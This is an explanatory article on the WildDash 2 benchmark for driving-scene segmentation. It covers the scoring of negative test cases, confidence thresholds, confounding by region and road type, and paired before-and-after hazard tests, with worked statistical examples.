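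The extra training raised PQ on WildDash 2 from 37.6% to 42.2% and lowered it on Mapillary's own images from 35.1% to 34.1%. The impact of road coverings, particles and underexposure fell by half or more, but the impact of the windscreen hardly changed. The mixture contained more hazards, but also more dashcam pictures from the countries and roads in WildDash, so mix150 may have improved partly because the test images were more like its training images.

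### Scoring negative test cases

In WildDash 2, 144 of the 776 test images (about 19%) are negative test cases, such as abstract paintings, an indoor volleyball match or a blank frame. In ordinary images, a pixel that the model marks as invalid counts as an error, so guessing can only help the model's score. The negative cases are meant to reward models that avoid guessing.

For semantic segmentation, WildDash accepts either "invalid" or the best label a person could give each pixel. In a street scene converted to black and white, for example, the best labels are those of the colour original. For panoptic segmentation, Zendel and colleagues keep every car or person the model has correctly found and set other segments that overlap it to invalid. They then replace the pixels marked as invalid with the best available labels, so that predicting "invalid" improves the model's score.

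The three models on the leaderboard scored only 11% to 15% on these images. By the rules above, a program that marked everything as invalid would score 100% on them and 0% on the ordinary images. The overall score weights the two groups by their share of the test images, so the program would get 18.6%, not far below the 24.2% that EffPS achieved. (The published overall scores are about a point lower than these weights would give.)

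In the 2018 experiments, Zendel and colleagues gave their best model an upside-down image of a street. It labelled the top of the picture partly as road and partly as sky, apparently because it had learned where in a picture each usually appears. Its confidence was significantly lower on altered and irrelevant images than on normal ones, so a developer could improve results by marking a pixel as invalid whenever the model's confidence is below a threshold. WildDash describes this as a quick fix and requires developers to apply the same threshold to every image.

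Suppose the score were the share of correct pixels, and a model got 80% right in ordinary images and 20% in negative cases. A threshold marks 5% of the correct pixels in ordinary images as invalid, which lowers that score to 76%, and 60% of the wrong pixels in negative cases, which raises that score to 68%. The overall score rises from 69% to about 75%. If only 1% of the images in operation were negative cases, the same threshold would lower the overall score from 79% to 76%, so the threshold with the highest leaderboard score is not necessarily the best one for a car. It might still be worth using, because a confident error in a blank frame could cause an accident.

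### Other differences between the images

The significance tests for WildDash compare different photographs, so they cannot show what caused a difference. Images with a hazard may also come from different countries, cameras or kinds of road than images without it, a problem statisticians call confounding.

Suppose a model scores 50% on European roads and 35% on roads elsewhere, and dust has no effect on it. Of the dusty images, 80% come from outside Europe, compared with 20% of the clear ones. The model's average is then

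- clear images: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 35% = 47%
- dusty images: 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 35% = 38%

and dust appears to have an impact of −19%. More images would make this result more significant, but not more correct. Comparing dusty and clear images separately for each region would remove the false effect.

In their 2018 experiments, Zendel and colleagues trained two copies of the same network on a similar number of images, one from Cityscapes, which covers German and Swiss cities, and the other from Mapillary Vistas. The Cityscapes copy scored 63.8% on Cityscapes itself but 15.4% on the WildDash test images, where the Mapillary copy scored 27.4%. The Cityscapes copy's training images came from a small region with uniform recording conditions, and this lowered its WildDash score more than most single hazards would.

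The score also depends on the type of road. Their best model scored 36.6% at roundabouts, 31.3% in cities and 19.6% in tunnels. They attribute the tunnel result to low light, plain surfaces and the small number of tunnels in the training images. If many of the severely underexposed images show tunnels, part of the apparent effect of underexposure comes from the plain surfaces and the lack of training images, which a longer exposure would not fix.

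### Changing one condition at a time

The most reliable way to avoid confounding is to test each scene twice and change only the hazard. The place, the camera and the pedestrian are then the same in both groups.

Suppose a tester photographs 100 scenes in clear air, each with one pedestrian, and adds the same fog to every picture:

| | Detected in fog | Missed in fog |
|---|---|---|
| **Detected in clear air** | 80 | 10 |
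| **Missed in clear air** | 1 | 9 |

The model detects the pedestrian in 90 of 100 scenes in clear air and in 81 of the same scenes in fog. The result is the same in both conditions for 89 scenes, so the comparison depends on the other 11. In ten of those, the model succeeds in clear air and fails in fog, and in one the reverse happens. If fog made no difference, both directions would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 1% of the time (the p-value). With 100 clear scenes and 100 different foggy ones, the same totals would give a p-value of about 7%. Pairing the images can therefore reveal an effect that separate groups of the same size would miss.

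The result depends on how realistic the artificial fog is. Testers can also look for pairs of real pictures that show the same place with and without the hazard. The Oxford RobotCar dataset, which Zendel and colleagues included in their survey, was recorded by a car that drove the same route through Oxford in different weather and seasons. Two pictures of one junction still differ in traffic and parked cars, but the street and the buildings are the same.

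A paired test measures a hazard's effect only under the conditions the tester kept constant. Dirt on a windscreen may appear harmless in tests at noon. Testing whether it interacts with low sun requires four versions of each scene. Suppose a model misses 2 of 100 pedestrians with high sun and clean glass, 3 with dirty glass, 5 with low sun, and 30 with both. Dirt alone adds one miss and low sun alone adds three, so without an interaction the model should miss about 6 with both, and the interaction accounts for the other 24 or so.

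### Newer models

The models in these experiments date from 2022 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. Bad weather is still a research problem, though. In UG2+'s *Track 2*, part of a 2026 competition, participants build segmentation models to handle rain, snow, fog and haze. The organisers justify the competition by saying that most vision algorithms assume clear weather and perform worse without it, but this statement is not a measurement of how much the latest models lose.

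Better training should help most when the picture still contains the necessary information. For example, a model can learn what snowy roads look like, and the halved impact of road coverings on mix150 is consistent with this. But if glare has pushed the pixels of both the coat and the road to 255, no model can distinguish them in that frame. A newer model may infer that a person is there from visible legs or earlier frames, but it may also report a person who is not there. Tests of newer models therefore need to count false detections as well as misses.

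A team can measure progress by running its old and new models on the same series of images, such as pedestrians at the fog levels in the earlier test specification, and recording where each model first fails. An average score over all the images would not show where that happens.
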